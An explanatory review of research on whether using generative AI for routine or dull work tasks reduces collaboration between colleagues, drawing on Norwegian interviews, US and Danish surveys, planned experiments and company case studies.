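# Does using generative AI for low-value tasks displace collaboration between colleagues?

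## What does it mean to say that AI displaces collaboration?

Generative AI is software that produces text, code or images on request. At work it mostly means large language models such as ChatGPT, Claude or Microsoft Copilot, which draft documents and answer questions. Gallup reported in 2026 that 30% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a week (cited in Chow, Deng and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Induced Social Erosion*). People often use these tools for work they find dull or unimportant. Some of that work used to involve asking a colleague to answer a question or read a draft, and researchers have begun to ask whether colleagues now interact less.

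*Employees are using ChatGPT for advice, but is this a good thing?* (Ulfsnes, Skarpen and Bekke, 2023) describes in-depth interviews that the Norwegian research institute SINTEF and the consultancy Knowit held with a small number of people in technology companies. Active users of ChatGPT mostly gave it boring, repetitive tasks, such as writing near-identical texts, compiling documents and getting past writer's block. Some said that a day's work now took an hour or two and that they felt more motivated. The researchers judged this use harmless, but they worried that some employees also took work questions to ChatGPT because they found it easier to talk to than senior colleagues. With ChatGPT, these employees didn't have to phrase questions politely or waste anyone's time. One manager said it might hurt to learn that colleagues would rather ask ChatGPT.

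The authors wrote the article for a financial newspaper and gave no counts. Ulfsnes, Moe and colleagues (2024) gave a fuller academic account in *Transforming Software Development with Generative AI*, based on 13 interviews. They found their interviewees by asking on Slack, a workplace chat service, for people who used generative AI for a wide range of activities. Such a sample can show that keen users have the habit, but not how common it is.

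It is also harder to tell harmless cases from worrying ones than the newspaper article suggests. The article counts writer's block among the boring tasks, but people in the 13 interviews described the same thing as asking for help when stuck, with ChatGPT taking the place of a team member. Someone who used to ask a colleague for that help has lost a conversation, even if the text was dull.

### What a dull task can be worth

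When people call a task low-value, they usually mean that it is dull, minor or a distraction from their main work. They are judging its value to themselves, and its value to the organisation may be quite different. Correcting a document may be dull, for example, but the organisation still needs the document to be right. When two people do a task together, it also has value for their relationship.

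Suppose an engineer in a town's water department has written a report on replacing a pipe under one street next spring, and asks a colleague to proofread it. Both consider this a chore. The colleague fixes a dozen commas, then notices that the street is the diversion route for a bridge repair she is working on, and warns the writer. The warning is worth far more to the town than the corrected commas. Each engineer has also learned what the other is doing, and the writer now knows whom to ask about bridges. Chow and colleagues describe everyday help of this kind as a social touchpoint through which workers build and sustain their connections. The warning, the trust and the knowledge of who knows what are side benefits that nobody asked for and that timesheets don't record.

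Most proofreading finds no clash. Suppose one reading in forty does, and an undetected clash takes forty hours of replanning. The average reading then saves the town an hour of work and also makes the text cleaner. If the colleague needs twenty minutes, the reading saves three times as much time as it takes, even though thirty-nine readings out of forty will look like a waste of her time.

A language model would fix the commas faster, but whether it would also flag the clash depends on what it can read. A general chatbot would have no information about the bridge. Chow and colleagues point out, however, that organisations increasingly build tools that draw on internal documents, past projects and team messages. Such a tool might catch the clash. The town would then have its warning, but the two engineers would know each other no better than before. Better software can therefore recover some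 of the collaboration's value to the organisation without restoring its value to the relationship.

People can also misjudge what a dull task does for them. *Kunstig intelligens i kunnskapsarbeid og samspillet med den norske modellen* (Kamsvåg, Andersen and Landmark, 2025), a SINTEF report on AI and Norwegian knowledge workers, argues that routine work has two secondary functions besides getting the task done. It rests the mind between harder tasks, and it trains newcomers. The report did not measure either effect. Resting the mind doesn't involve colleagues, so automating a dull task can take that benefit away from a worker without reducing their contact with anyone.

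### Whether a colleague was there to lose

So it matters how the person would have done the task without AI. Some tasks they would have done alone. A manager whom Ulfsnes and colleagues interviewed used to spend a lot of time finding, adapting and merging previous customer bids, and now finished a bid in twenty minutes with AI. By this account no one else had taken part, so AI saved the manager hours of searching without replacing any conversation. Many of the near-routine tasks that keep skilled people from work they value more, which an MIT working group calls the bottleneck problem, are also solitary.

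Other tasks are joint, such as pair programming, where two developers write code together and their conversation is a large part of the work. Developers in the Norwegian interviews said they did less pair programming because explaining a problem to ChatGPT gave them the benefit they used to get from explaining it to a partner.

Other tasks are ones a worker would have passed to someone else, such as a question for a senior colleague, a request in a Slack channel, or a piece of code that a data scientist might have asked a developer to write. Such tasks make up most of the same MIT group's cafeteria problem, which is having to find and consult experts around an organisation to complete one piece of work. Passing on a task may take only two short emails, but they may be the sender's only contact with that department all year.

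AI can displace an exchange only where there was one, which means in joint and passed-on tasks. A list of what people use AI for is therefore not enough to estimate displacement, because the name of a task doesn't show who else was involved. In an early study of ChatGPT at work, Retkowsky, Hafermalz and Huysman identified six uses: searching for information, brainstorming, structuring content, writing a first draft, embellishing text and proofing. Each of these could be done alone, done jointly or passed on. For example, people proofread their own emails alone, proofread a report with a colleague and send a brochure to the communications department for proofreading.

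Using AI for solitary tasks can still affect contact between colleagues indirectly, by freeing time. A working paper from the business school INSEAD, *GenAI adoption increases the density of knowledge and collaboration networks*, gives two reasons why contact might rise: AI frees time that people can spend on collaboration, and it makes them more valuable to others as sources of knowledge. But people could just as well spend the freed time on more solitary work, which would leave the amount of contact unchanged.

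### What counts as displacement

AI displaces collaboration when using it causes colleagues to have fewer exchanges with each other. An exchange is one occasion when a worker asks, tells, checks with or helps a colleague. Measuring displacement requires comparing the number of exchanges with the number the same people would have had over the same period without AI. A comparison with last year is not enough, because contact also falls when a project ends or a team starts working from home.

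Colleagues can change what they talk about or whom they talk to without talking less, and if they do talk less, they may be glad of it. For example, an analyst who consults colleagues ten times a week, six of those times with one senior colleague, might start using an AI tool and still consult colleagues ten times a week, but go to the senior colleague less often.

A worker who uses AI may still consult people ten times a week, but about different things. She might stop asking where a figure comes from and start asking whether the argument holds up. Or she might ask about the tool. Ulfsnes and colleagues heard of a new practice, "pair prompt engineering", in which two people work out together how to instruct the AI. The experiment planned in *Generative AI and the Restructuring of Workplace Collaboration* (De Stefano and Oseguera, 2026) would distinguish this change from a fall in contact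 by measuring how often workers consult teammates and supervisors, at what point in the task they do so, and what they talk about. A worker who drafts alone and consults a teammate afterwards has changed the timing of the exchange, but may not consult teammates any less often.

She may also still consult people ten times a week but see the senior colleague only twice, because her contact has moved to other people. The total is unchanged, but that one relationship has shrunk by two thirds. If the senior colleague taught her the job, this may matter more than a modest fall spread over everyone. Mousavi and Huysman, writing in the journal *Strategic Organization*, describe the effect of generative AI in these terms, as a rerouting of the ways employees cross paths. They expect expertise, trust and collegiality to stop flowing as they did if organisations don't manage AI use, but think that deliberate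 management could make the rerouting strengthen ties between employees.

Finally, her consultations may fall from ten to six, and the senior colleague may be delighted. This is displacement by the definition above, and the disagreement is about whether anyone is worse off. Organisational researchers call the exhaustion from too many requests and meetings "collaborative overload", and Chow and colleagues note that requests for help take a colleague's time, attention and energy and can leave the person who asked feeling indebted. AI that answers the routine questions could protect a relationship by removing the interruptions that strained it. Several of the Norwegian interviewees saw their own behaviour this way, as being considerate.

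Still, an exchange may have been worth having even if nobody misses it. The person who stops asking knows only her own side. Research on software developers, which Ulfsnes and colleagues cite, found that interruptions from co-workers hurt concentration but that developers found it rewarding to help a co-worker, so the helper may miss an exchange that the asker was glad to drop. The case of the water department engineers is worse, because if the writer had used a chatbot, neither of them would have known that a warning was missing until the diverted traffic reached the roadworks, and perhaps not even then.

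### How researchers can tell

*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes that research on generative AI focuses primarily on individual productivity, although most work happens in teams and organisations, and that evidence on collective work remains limited. The available evidence comes from four kinds of study, each with different strengths.

In a field experiment, researchers randomly choose which workers in a real workplace get the AI tool. People who choose to use AI differ from people who don't. They may be more curious, busier, or already less inclined to ask others for help. With a large enough group, random assignment spreads these differences evenly, so any later gap between workers with and without the tool is due to the tool. Researchers often measure the gap using logs of email, meetings, chat and document use, so they don't have to rely on people's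 memories. But the logs miss conversations in the corridor, and they can be hard to interpret. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) found that workers who used Microsoft Copilot spent less time on email and no less time in meetings. Less time on email could mean fewer exchanges, or the same exchanges typed faster.

Collaboration is hard to study by giving an AI tool to randomly chosen individuals. If one of two colleagues who used to talk gets the tool, the other's exchanges fall too, so the tool also affects the comparison group and the experiment understates its effect. Researchers avoid this by randomly assigning whole teams. De Stefano and Oseguera assign pairs. Their plan, registered in June 2026, is to hire 330 freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork, with 110 working alone and 220 in pairs. They plan to give half of each group an AI tool and log every message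 to a partner or to a supervisor who holds information about the firm. Registering the measures in advance makes it harder to choose a favorable one later. The design has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.40 standard deviations, or four tenths of the typical spread between workers, so it could easily miss a smaller fall in contact. The freelancers also meet for only one job and have no long-standing relationships that AI could weaken, which limits what the experiment can show about trust.

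Companies seldom assign software at random, but they often introduce it in stages, which lets researchers run a staggered rollout study. If the Oslo office gets an AI tool in January and the Bergen office in June, researchers can compare contact between colleagues in the two offices during the months in between. The comparison assumes that, without the tool, contact would have followed parallel trends in both offices. Researchers can check whether the trends were parallel before January, but not whether they would have stayed that way. If Oslo went first because its managers were reorganising the office anyway, the effects of the reorganisation and the AI are hard to separate. However, such studies can cover many people in their ordinary jobs, for longer than most experiments last.

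A vignette study uses invented scenarios instead of a real workplace, which gives researchers more control. Chow and colleagues had 248 US knowledge workers each read ten short scenarios, drawn from a set of 36, about preparing a presentation due the same day. The worker used AI in some scenarios and not in others. After each one, participants rated on a five-point scale how far they would, for example, seek a named colleague's feedback. Because the researchers write the scenarios and decide who reads which, they can attribute a difference in the answers to the use of AI. But participants were reporting intentions, after a median of 37 seconds per scenario, about colleagues they had never met, so their reluctance to bother a real colleague may be stronger or weaker than their answers suggest. The study also included only people who already used AI at work a few times a week and did not distrust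 it, so the results describe users like these and not the whole workforce.

Surveys reach the most people at the least cost, and they are the only one of the four methods that routinely asks workers about their colleagues and how they feel about those colleagues. They are therefore well suited to finding out whether workers miss the contact they have lost or are glad to be rid of it. But they are poor at establishing cause. If heavy AI users report fewer conversations with colleagues, AI may have replaced those conversations, or people with nobody to ask may have turned to AI. Answers about behaviour also depend on memory, and few people could say how many questions they asked colleagues in an ordinary week last spring.

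## Which tasks do workers and managers hand to AI, and do they consider them low-value?

In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) at Stanford University surveyed 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations between January and May 2025, recruiting most of them through the online platforms Prolific and Upwork. The survey covered 844 computer-based tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people in each occupation do. Each worker talked aloud about their job and considered whether they enjoyed a task and whether automation might cost them their job. They then rated how much they wanted an AI system to do the whole task for them, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely").

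The average rating was above the midpoint of 3 on 46.1% of the tasks. It reached 4 on only 7% of tasks and fell to 2 or below on only 6%. Workers who gave a rating of 3 or more could choose several reasons. In 69% of cases they said that automation would free their time for high-value work. They called the task repetitive in 47% of cases, expected better quality in 47% and found the task stressful in about a quarter. These reasons don't all mean that the task is low-value, since someone who hopes that AI will do a job better cares about the result.

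| Task | Average wish for automation (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Tax preparers: schedule appointments with clients | 5.00 |
| Emergency call handlers: keep staff rosters and pager files | 4.67 |
| Payroll clerks: correct earlier errors in pay | 4.60 |
| Data entry keyers: log completed work | 4.25 |
| Editors: assign stories to writers | 1.80 |
| Librarians: catalogue books and other materials | 1.67 |
| Video game designers: give feedback to designers and other colleagues | 1.67 |
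| Ticket agents: trace lost baggage | 1.50 |

Workers were keenest to hand over records, schedules and corrections. They wanted to keep creative work and some of their dealings with other people, such as game designers' feedback to colleagues. But scheduling appointments also involves other people, and cataloguing books, which they wanted to keep, looks about as routine as keeping a log.

The highest and lowest average ratings also rest on few answers. The researchers collected about 7,000 ratings, at most about eight per task, and an average of 1.67 can come from just three people. People who rated the same task often disagreed. After Shao and colleagues allowed for workers' backgrounds and attitudes, differences between tasks accounted for only 5% of the remaining variation in ratings. Some of the rest must be noise, but some probably comes from people who do the same task and value it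 differently.

Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026) looked more directly at value in *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* They had 202 US workers rate a total of 171 tasks from their own occupations on five statements drawn from the anthropologist David Graeber's theory of "bullshit jobs". The statements included that the task felt pointless and that nothing important would change if the worker stopped doing it. The more pointless a task seemed, the more workers wanted AI to do it. A one-standard-deviation increase in pointlessness went with a 0.39-point increase in how much they wanted this, on the same five-point scale that the Stanford researchers used. Routine procedures such as processing loan applications scored as more pointless, while coordinating with people, such as conferring with other staff to plan lessons, often scored as less pointless.

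So workers mostly want to hand over tasks they don't value, and many of them value working with colleagues. Based on these answers, handing over those tasks would leave most collaboration unchanged, but only if workers actually use AI for them and the tasks don't involve colleagues.

### What workers use AI for

Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, measured which tasks workers use AI for, rather than which tasks they want it to do. They pooled four rounds of their national survey of US adults under 65, from August 2025 to May 2026, with almost 14,000 workers. They showed each worker the ten most important tasks in their occupation, again from O*NET, and asked which ones they did and which ones generative AI regularly helped with.

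By May 2026, 45% of workers used generative AI for their jobs. The researchers call this use widespread but shallow. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers used it. For more than 40% of tasks, at least a fifth of the people doing the task used it. But fewer than 3% of tasks had a majority using AI, and no task had more than 70% using it.

The top-ranked tasks were reading documents for technical information (61%), preparing research reports (61%) and analysing data for trends (58%). Few people would consider these low-value. "Collaborate with others to determine design specifications or details" also made the top ten, at 55%. It is unclear from the answers whether AI replaced one of the collaborators or only wrote up what they had agreed.

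AI use was low in many jobs made up largely of routine work. Only 27% of data entry keyers, 17% of medical secretaries and 8% of receptionists used it. The rate for checking documents for accuracy or compliance, a typical chore, was 8%, although scores based on AI's technical capabilities had predicted 28%. Bick and colleagues suggest that confidential data, compliance rules, weaker technical skills and fixed procedures limit clerical workers' use of AI, while people with more freedom over how they work find their own uses for it. People with the most routine work may therefore be among those who hand the least of it to AI.

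Shao and colleagues had already suspected a mismatch between what workers want to automate and what they use AI for. They compared workers' wishes with records of conversations on Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from December 2024 and January 2025. The ten occupations whose members most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26% of use. This comparison is weak, because the software that sorts conversations into tasks usually doesn't know the user's job. Bick and colleagues found that more than 15% of ChatGPT messages were classified as editing, although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists editing as a task. Their own figures on clerical workers don't have this problem, and are better evidence that workers' use of AI differs from their wishes.

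### Do people use AI on the tasks they don't value?

The simplest test would be to ask people how much they value each of their tasks and whether they use AI for it. The Stanford survey by Shao and colleagues recorded workers' wishes for each task but not whether they used AI for it. Bick and colleagues recorded use but not how workers felt about the tasks. Other studies give partial answers, which point to different conclusions.

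*Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used the same 202 workers and 171 tasks as Ghia and colleagues. It found that workers felt more creative, happier and freer in the tasks that AI is most likely to affect. They linked the tasks least likely to be affected with relationships and meeting people in person. If use followed this pattern, AI would be taking over some of the best parts of people's jobs. But Ranjit and colleagues judged which tasks AI might affect by comparing them with patents, not by asking who used it. Bick and colleagues found that the scores of this kind that they tested explained only 7% to 44% of the differences in use between tasks.

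*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed 289 US adults about AI agents at work and in everyday life. People who worried that automation would make an activity less fulfilling were less willing to automate it, while people who had already used AI for a task were more willing. These results are consistent with people using AI for things they are glad to give up, but also with people getting used to the help and then wanting more of it.

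In Bick and colleagues' data, the task a worker was doing explained 11% of the variation in whether the worker used AI for it. Adding who the worker was raised this to 44%. One worker may use AI for many tasks while a colleague with the same job does even the dull ones by hand. This doesn't fit well with the idea that everyone ranks their tasks by value and gives AI the bottom half, although workers' own opinions of each task could explain some of the remaining variation.

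Another difficulty is that people may use AI for only part of a task. Suppose a consultant enjoys writing reports but hates paraphrasing the background section, and gives only that part to AI. Bick and colleagues would correctly record AI use on "prepare research reports", one of the more interesting items on the list, but she would have handed over only the part she considers a chore. Bick and colleagues point out that editing is usually part of a larger task, such as drafting a legal document. High rates of AI use on interesting tasks therefore don't prove that people are giving away the interesting work.

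Alcaras and Ricci (2025), in *Configuration Work*, came closer to observing such choices by following eight Master's students at the Paris university Sciences Po for seven months from September 2024. The students were doing internships, consulting projects or research in fields such as law and economics. They shared about 600 of their conversations with language models, kept written notes and met regularly to discuss them. Over time they gave the models more of the tasks they called boring or uncreative, especially paraphrasing. They also chose tasks whose results they could easily check, such as writing computer code, which either runs or doesn't.

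One student, Guillaume, hadn't found certain tasks boring before he used a language model for them, and said that "the way we use it creates the boredom". Another, Constance, remembered that getting her own code to work used to feel like an event. She now felt like "an interface" for code that already existed. If this is common, when AI users call a task dull in a survey, the dullness may be an effect of their AI use rather than the reason for it.

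This evidence doesn't show whether people mainly give AI the tasks they don't value. Most likely, people who use AI a lot give it the tedious parts of many tasks, including tasks they care about, while much of the routine work in other people's jobs is still done without AI. This matters for collaboration because a tedious part of a valued task, such as checking the figures in a report, may be something the writer used to go to a colleague for.

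### Does the saved time go to better work?

Most workers in the Stanford survey who wanted automation said they wanted it to free them for high-value work. That will happen only if the dull task takes less time in total and they spend the time saved on something better. The evidence from the French students casts doubt on both.

They found tedious tasks easier, and some of them did more of them. Agnès said she was spending too much time on the literature review for her research and should get back to thinking. Constance feared that economists would use the time they gained to build fancier methods that impress people. If a literature summary takes three hours by hand and one hour with AI, a researcher who still writes one a week gains two hours. One who now writes three has no more time for thinking than before, though the extra summaries may be worth having. If each summary also needs another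 half hour of prompting and checking, she loses an hour and a half.

The half-hour matters. Nobody in the group enjoyed prompting, and several found that the model sped up writing but gave them much more to read, because they had to check fluent text for errors. Alcaras and Ricci call this extra labour "cluttering". Better tools could reduce it, but as a tool becomes easier to use, people may be more tempted to do more of what it does well.

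Eight students at one elite university can show how this happens but not how often, and people at the start of their careers may have less say than others over how they use the time they save. In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed about 25,000 workers in Denmark across eleven occupations where chatbots are likely to be useful, including teachers, accountants, office clerks and software developers. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours.

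Among chatbot users, 85% said they had spent saved time on other job tasks, and fewer than 10% had taken more breaks or leisure. About 30% had spent more time on the same tasks where they had saved it, which resembles what Agnès described. Users could do more than one of these, so the percentages add up to more than 100. The records show no effect on earnings or recorded hours, and the estimates are precise enough to rule out average changes of more than 2%. So the saved time mostly stayed inside the working day.

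This is good evidence against the most pessimistic reading of the French study, that dull work expands to fill the time. It is much weaker evidence that people moved on to better work, because "other job tasks" could mean any kind of work. Chatbots also created new tasks. About 8% of users reported such tasks in workplaces where the employer did nothing to promote chatbots, and about 17% did where the employer encouraged their use, supplied a tool or offered training. About 42% of the new AI-related tasks involved producing content, such as drafting marketing copy with a chatbot, about 35% involved checking the quality of AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance, and about a quarter involved fitting AI into the workplace.

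Some of this may be interesting, but the French students found checking AI-generated text tiring. One in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot, and so had saved no time with one, also reported extra work because of AI, mostly monitoring and responding to pupils' use of it.

Danish workers weren't asked whether they spent the time they saved with colleagues. One of the new tasks they described, drawing up a firm's rules for AI, probably involves talking to other people, whereas a person can review a chatbot's draft alone. An average across both kinds of work could hide a rise in contact between colleagues for some employees and a fall for others.

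### Managers and their staff

Managers do many of the things that AI helps with most, such as writing reports and plans. In Bick and colleagues' survey, 80% of chief executives used generative AI at work, compared with the 17% of medical secretaries and 8% of receptionists mentioned above. But rank doesn't fully explain the difference, since the figure was 78% among managers of computer and information systems and 79% among software developers, many of whom work under them. Managers and staff may use AI about equally in an office where everyone works with text or code, while a hospital chief executive who uses it may be making decisions about people who mostly don't.

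These figures count everyone who uses AI for work, so they don't show how often managers use it. *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (Kemp, 2026) reports a February 2026 survey of 23,717 US employees by the polling company Gallup. Among those who used AI, 21% of leaders said it had had an extremely positive effect on their productivity, compared with 13% of employees without a leadership role. These answers describe benefit rather than how often each group uses AI, and people who have backed a new tool may judge its benefit generously. Kemp attributes the difference partly to leaders' greater exposure to AI and partly to the kind of work they do.

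It is harder to say which tasks managers hand over. Kemp mentions analysis, communication and planning, without giving a share for each. Bick and colleagues found that people used AI 52% of the times they developed business or marketing plans and 40% of the times they resolved personnel or operational problems, but these rates include non-managers. Resolving a personnel problem is also hardly routine work. Managers are often said to delegate reports, performance reviews and everyday emails to AI. The Norwegian manager who finished customer bids in twenty minutes is an example of delegating reports, but one example can't show how common this is.

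In the Stanford ratings, people who organise others' work seem more willing to hand AI the record-keeping than the organising, although again only a handful of people rated each task. Quality control managers gave an average of 4.50 to having AI direct the tracking of defects and test results. Editors gave an average of 1.80 to having it assign stories to writers, and secretaries gave 1.67 to having it set schedules and keep track of clerical staff's daily work.

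Shao and colleagues' study doesn't show whether managers and workers agree on which tasks are low-value, because it compared workers with 52 AI experts. The two groups chose the same level of human involvement for only 27% of the tasks, and on nearly half the workers wanted more than the experts thought necessary. But the experts were judging what AI could do, while a manager has to judge what the organisation needs. To compare managers with workers, researchers would have to ask supervisors and the people who report to them about the same list of tasks.

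Workers and managers may disagree about which tasks are low-value, because managers have to answer for compliance and accountability, which Ghia and colleagues note that seemingly pointless tasks can serve. Emergency call handlers, for example, badly wanted to stop keeping rosters and pager files, but their supervisor needs those files to be right when a crew has to be called out at night. Ticket agents, by contrast, wanted to keep tracing lost bags, a task that an airline manager counting minutes per passenger might gladly automate.

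Colleagues can disagree in the same way. One nurse in Ghia and colleagues' study rated ordering and interpreting diagnostic tests as highly purposeful, and recording patients' vital signs as less meaningful. The nurse on the next shift, who uses those records to judge whether a patient is getting worse, might rank the two tasks in the opposite order.

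## How could handing over an unvalued task cut a colleague out?

*Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026) describes a hospital system that built a language-model tool to summarise patients' notes for nurses handing over to the next shift. Good handovers prevent medical errors, but handovers there took so long that nurses often got home late. A summary could make the handover quicker and more complete, but it could also shorten a conversation between two nurses who may otherwise hardly see each other.

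Armstrong and Shah report the findings of the MIT working group that named the bottleneck and cafeteria problems. Between 2023 and 2025 the group interviewed people in charge of AI at more than 20 companies, and more than 50 organisations sent representatives to its meetings. Most were large, established firms in health care and life sciences, retail, finance and property, or manufacturing, and many appear under invented names. Google's Digital Future Initiative and the Siegel Family Endowment paid for the work. The interviewees were often managers rather than the people whose work the tools changed, so the study is better evidence of what companies wanted AI to do than of what happened between colleagues. Several of the companies wanted AI to remove the need to consult a colleague.

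### Predicting what an expert would say

Bottleneck tasks, the near-routine work that takes up experts' time, vary too much for older software to automate. Companies that give them to AI usually have the expert review a draft instead of writing one. Some of these tasks already involved another person. Mass General Brigham, a hospital network, had been sending recordings of patient visits to an office abroad, where medical professionals transcribed them and added billing codes. It tried using a language model for this work, with the doctor checking the note as before. The doctor probably lost little collaboration, since the office had been sending back a document to check.

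Human resources is a more complicated case. HR staff are the bottleneck because they get many versions of the same few questions, so companies wanted AI to answer the routine ones and pass the harder ones to a person. But an employee asking how parental leave works may not consider the question routine, and may have wanted to bring up something else once the conversation had started.

In the cafeteria problem, the task itself is to consult other people. The name comes from companies that told the researchers they dealt with it by going to the cafeteria, finding the person with the right expertise and asking. The AI tool predicts how the organisation's experts would answer, using the organisation's documents and public information. The person putting the document together gets an answer faster, and the experts don't have to give one.

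Bristol Myers Squibb, a large drug maker, wanted an AI tool to draft sections of its applications for new drug approval. The tool would work from the documents produced over years of research and trials, so that the team wouldn't have to track down one expert after another. Companies could once take up to 12 months after a clinical trial to prepare an application. The industry had cut this to about six, and Bristol Myers Squibb aimed for three or four. Early versions of the tool failed, and the company was ready to shelve the project before it set up a programme in which teams improved their AI tools in two-week rounds. Faster paperwork gets new treatments to patients sooner, so the exchanges with experts that the tool removes would have to be very valuable to justify keeping them all.

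MFS, an investment firm, had a similar aim on a smaller scale. It wins clients by answering their questionnaires and requests for proposals, and an internal team had to collect the answers from experts across the firm, which took a little time from many people. The firm wanted AI to match each question with already approved text and write a first draft for the team to edit.

Each of those experts may well have seen the request as a minor interruption, and none of them could judge the combined value of all the requests. Suppose one expert has changed her mind about a market since she last approved a paragraph on it. If the team asks her, she will tell them, but if the tool reuses the paragraph, the client gets her new view only if an editor happens to know about it. She also no longer hears what clients are asking about. However, approved text has been checked, unlike an answer given over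 lunch, and an expert in a hurry can also be wrong.

The tool is also safest for experienced workers, who need the experts least. Armstrong and Shah point out that a novice couldn't use AI to assemble a drug application, because they couldn't tell whether the draft was right and would have to rely on trusted human experts. Someone who has done the job for years can check the draft against what the experts have told them, which limits the immediate damage from consulting them less, as long as the expertise doesn't change quickly.

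At a large retailer that the study calls Tau, store assistants had a tablet app for looking up company information, but it mostly returned links instead of answers. Assistants who couldn't answer a customer's question typically had to contact a manager or someone who knew the subject. Tau added a chatbot to the app so that assistants could answer faster and without disturbing colleagues.

The tool was built to replace questions about stock, but assistants then began typing in questions that the developers hadn't expected, some of which revealed insecurities about the job or tensions in their teams. Armstrong and Shah see this as a new way for workers to give managers feedback that they may never have given otherwise. Some assistants might have told a colleague instead, though others would probably have told nobody.

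One financial organisation told the group it was concerned that the rise of generative AI had coincided with less collaboration in its teams. Armstrong and Shah suggest that tools for the cafeteria problem could be a cause, because collecting expertise is also a social process that can give people a shared understanding and help them on later projects. They add that people may find a project less attractive if they have to complete it alone. Their advice that employers should preserve teamwork rests partly on this one firm's impression, and the group didn't measure how often people consulted each other.

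### The social cost of asking

Companies that build these tools want to save time, but a worker may choose AI on her own to avoid admitting to a colleague that she can't solve a problem herself. Chow and colleagues call this the help-seeker's dilemma, in which people weigh the benefit of help against the psychological and social costs of asking. They may look less competent to a colleague or manager, and they may feel that they owe a favour. Asking a chatbot privately avoids both problems. Chow and colleagues cite a study by Zhai and Qu which found that people felt more autonomous and less indebted when they got help from AI rather than from colleagues, and that this led them to seek more help from AI later.

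A mechanical engineer at a manufacturer that Armstrong and Shah call Phi wanted to program the electronics in his prototypes. He had tried to learn from online forums, where people were rude and belittling. An AI coding tool gave cheerful answers to the same kind of question, and the firm held up his use of it as a model. The people on the forums were strangers, so he lost no relationship at work by leaving them. But an employee whose colleagues are just as rude when asked for help has as much reason to turn to AI.

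In *Overcoming the Help-Seeker's Dilemma*, Cleavenger and Munyon (2015) put participants in a work scenario designed to make them fail and let them request help through a computer channel. Before the work period ended, 83% had asked. They asked sooner when they were anonymous, when helping norms were strong and when people's goals depended on one another. The experiment predates chatbots, but it helps to explain their appeal, since a chatbot offers something close to anonymity. It also suggests that a workplace where people expect to help each other can make it easier to ask a colleague. Chow and colleagues cite earlier research in which helping norms had a stronger influence on whether people asked for help than the type of task or their self-esteem did.

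How hard it is to ask a colleague also depends on who is asking. *AI changes how rookies seek help and adjust at work*, by Zhao, describes a survey of more than 400 people with less than six months in their organisation. Newcomers who cared most about standing out as competent tended to ask colleagues, since asking let them show initiative. Those who cared most about not looking incompetent tended to ask AI. If this pattern is general, AI draws away the questions of the people who already found it hardest to approach anyone. Some of those questions might never have reached a colleague, and AI would then have displaced nothing. But a shy newcomer who does eventually ask a colleague can build bonds that a confident one already has. Zhao and her co-authors found that asking colleagues strengthened newcomers' social bonds, while asking AI helped them get their work done faster.

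People who avoid asking for help may also be wrong about how asking looks. Ciciora (2021), in *How asking for help can benefit (or hurt) your job review*, reports research by Yihao Liu, Fan Xuan Chen and others which found that employees who asked for help in order to master a task tended to get better performance ratings. If asking contributed to those ratings, an employee who takes such questions to a chatbot loses that benefit to avoid a bad impression they only imagined. But the finding is a correlation, and people who want to master their work may earn better ratings for other reasons.

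AI may also make asking a coworker for help more awkward. Chow and colleagues suggest that once AI is available, workers may think others expect them to solve problems alone. They didn't test this, but it would explain how AI could lead people to ask coworkers fewer questions, even about things it can't answer well. Someone who could have tried the chatbot first may feel she has to justify interrupting a coworker.

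Colleagues may find the change hard to notice. For *Managing a ChatGPT-empowered workforce* (2024), Retkowsky, Hafermalz and Huysman drew on the experiences of 50 early adopters, who began by experimenting with ChatGPT privately and came to rely on it regularly at work. They concluded that this private use threatens knowledge ties, the connections through which people share what they know, and that managers have difficulty seeing it. People also have a reason to keep quiet about using AI, because several studies that Chow and colleagues cite found that others see workers who use it as lazier or less competent. A colleague who gets fewer questions may therefore assume there are fewer problems.

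### Doing work that belonged to someone else

AI can also let people do a task that they would have passed to a colleague. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye, of the University of California, Berkeley, describe this in *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, a *Harvard Business Review* article with early findings from a US technology company of about 200 people. The study ran from April to December 2025, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026). Ye told Laura Counts, of the university's business school, that the researchers regularly visited the company, sat in on meetings and held more than 40 interviews. They asked people to describe their work and explain what they now attempted that they wouldn't have before.

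Employees worked faster, did a wider range of tasks and worked in more hours of the day, often without being asked. Tom's Hardware's *Using AI actually increases burnout despite productivity improvements, study shows* reports that product managers and designers began writing code, and researchers took on engineering tasks. People across the company attempted work they would previously have "outsourced, deferred, or avoided entirely".

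The effect on collaboration depends on what would have happened to the task without AI. If someone would have outsourced it, doing it herself removes an exchange with whoever used to do it. If she would have put it off or never done it, no colleague loses a request. A designer who builds a small prototype that the engineers would never have had time for takes no work away from them, and may now have more to discuss with them. Ranganathan and Ye found that people took on other people's work as well as work that wouldn't have happened, but they haven't published how much of each.

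One of the property companies in the MIT study, which Armstrong and Shah call Gamma, provides a clearer case of a lost request. Its brokers often had to ask the technical team for market figures, which might take a long exchange. Gamma wanted AI to let brokers query the database themselves in ordinary language. Getting a figure is a chore for a broker to finish before serving a client, but the exchange also lets the technical team learn what brokers are trying to find out and point out when a figure doesn't mean what the broker thinks. Armstrong and Shah raise a related doubt, that brokers may still need to understand the market's underlying patterns to interpret the tool's answers.

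Atlassian's *New research reveals how AI is making jobs bigger* (2026), based on a survey of 1,000 US knowledge workers in May and June 2026, found signs of the same behaviour across many employers. The heaviest AI users were about twice as likely as others to handle specialised tasks with AI without involving an expert, and nearly twice as likely to take on other teams' work. They were 72% more likely than non-users to report an increase in work across departments, which could mean more contact with other teams. But when Atlassian asked people how they spent their time, every group of AI users ranked connecting with colleagues last, while non-users ranked it third.

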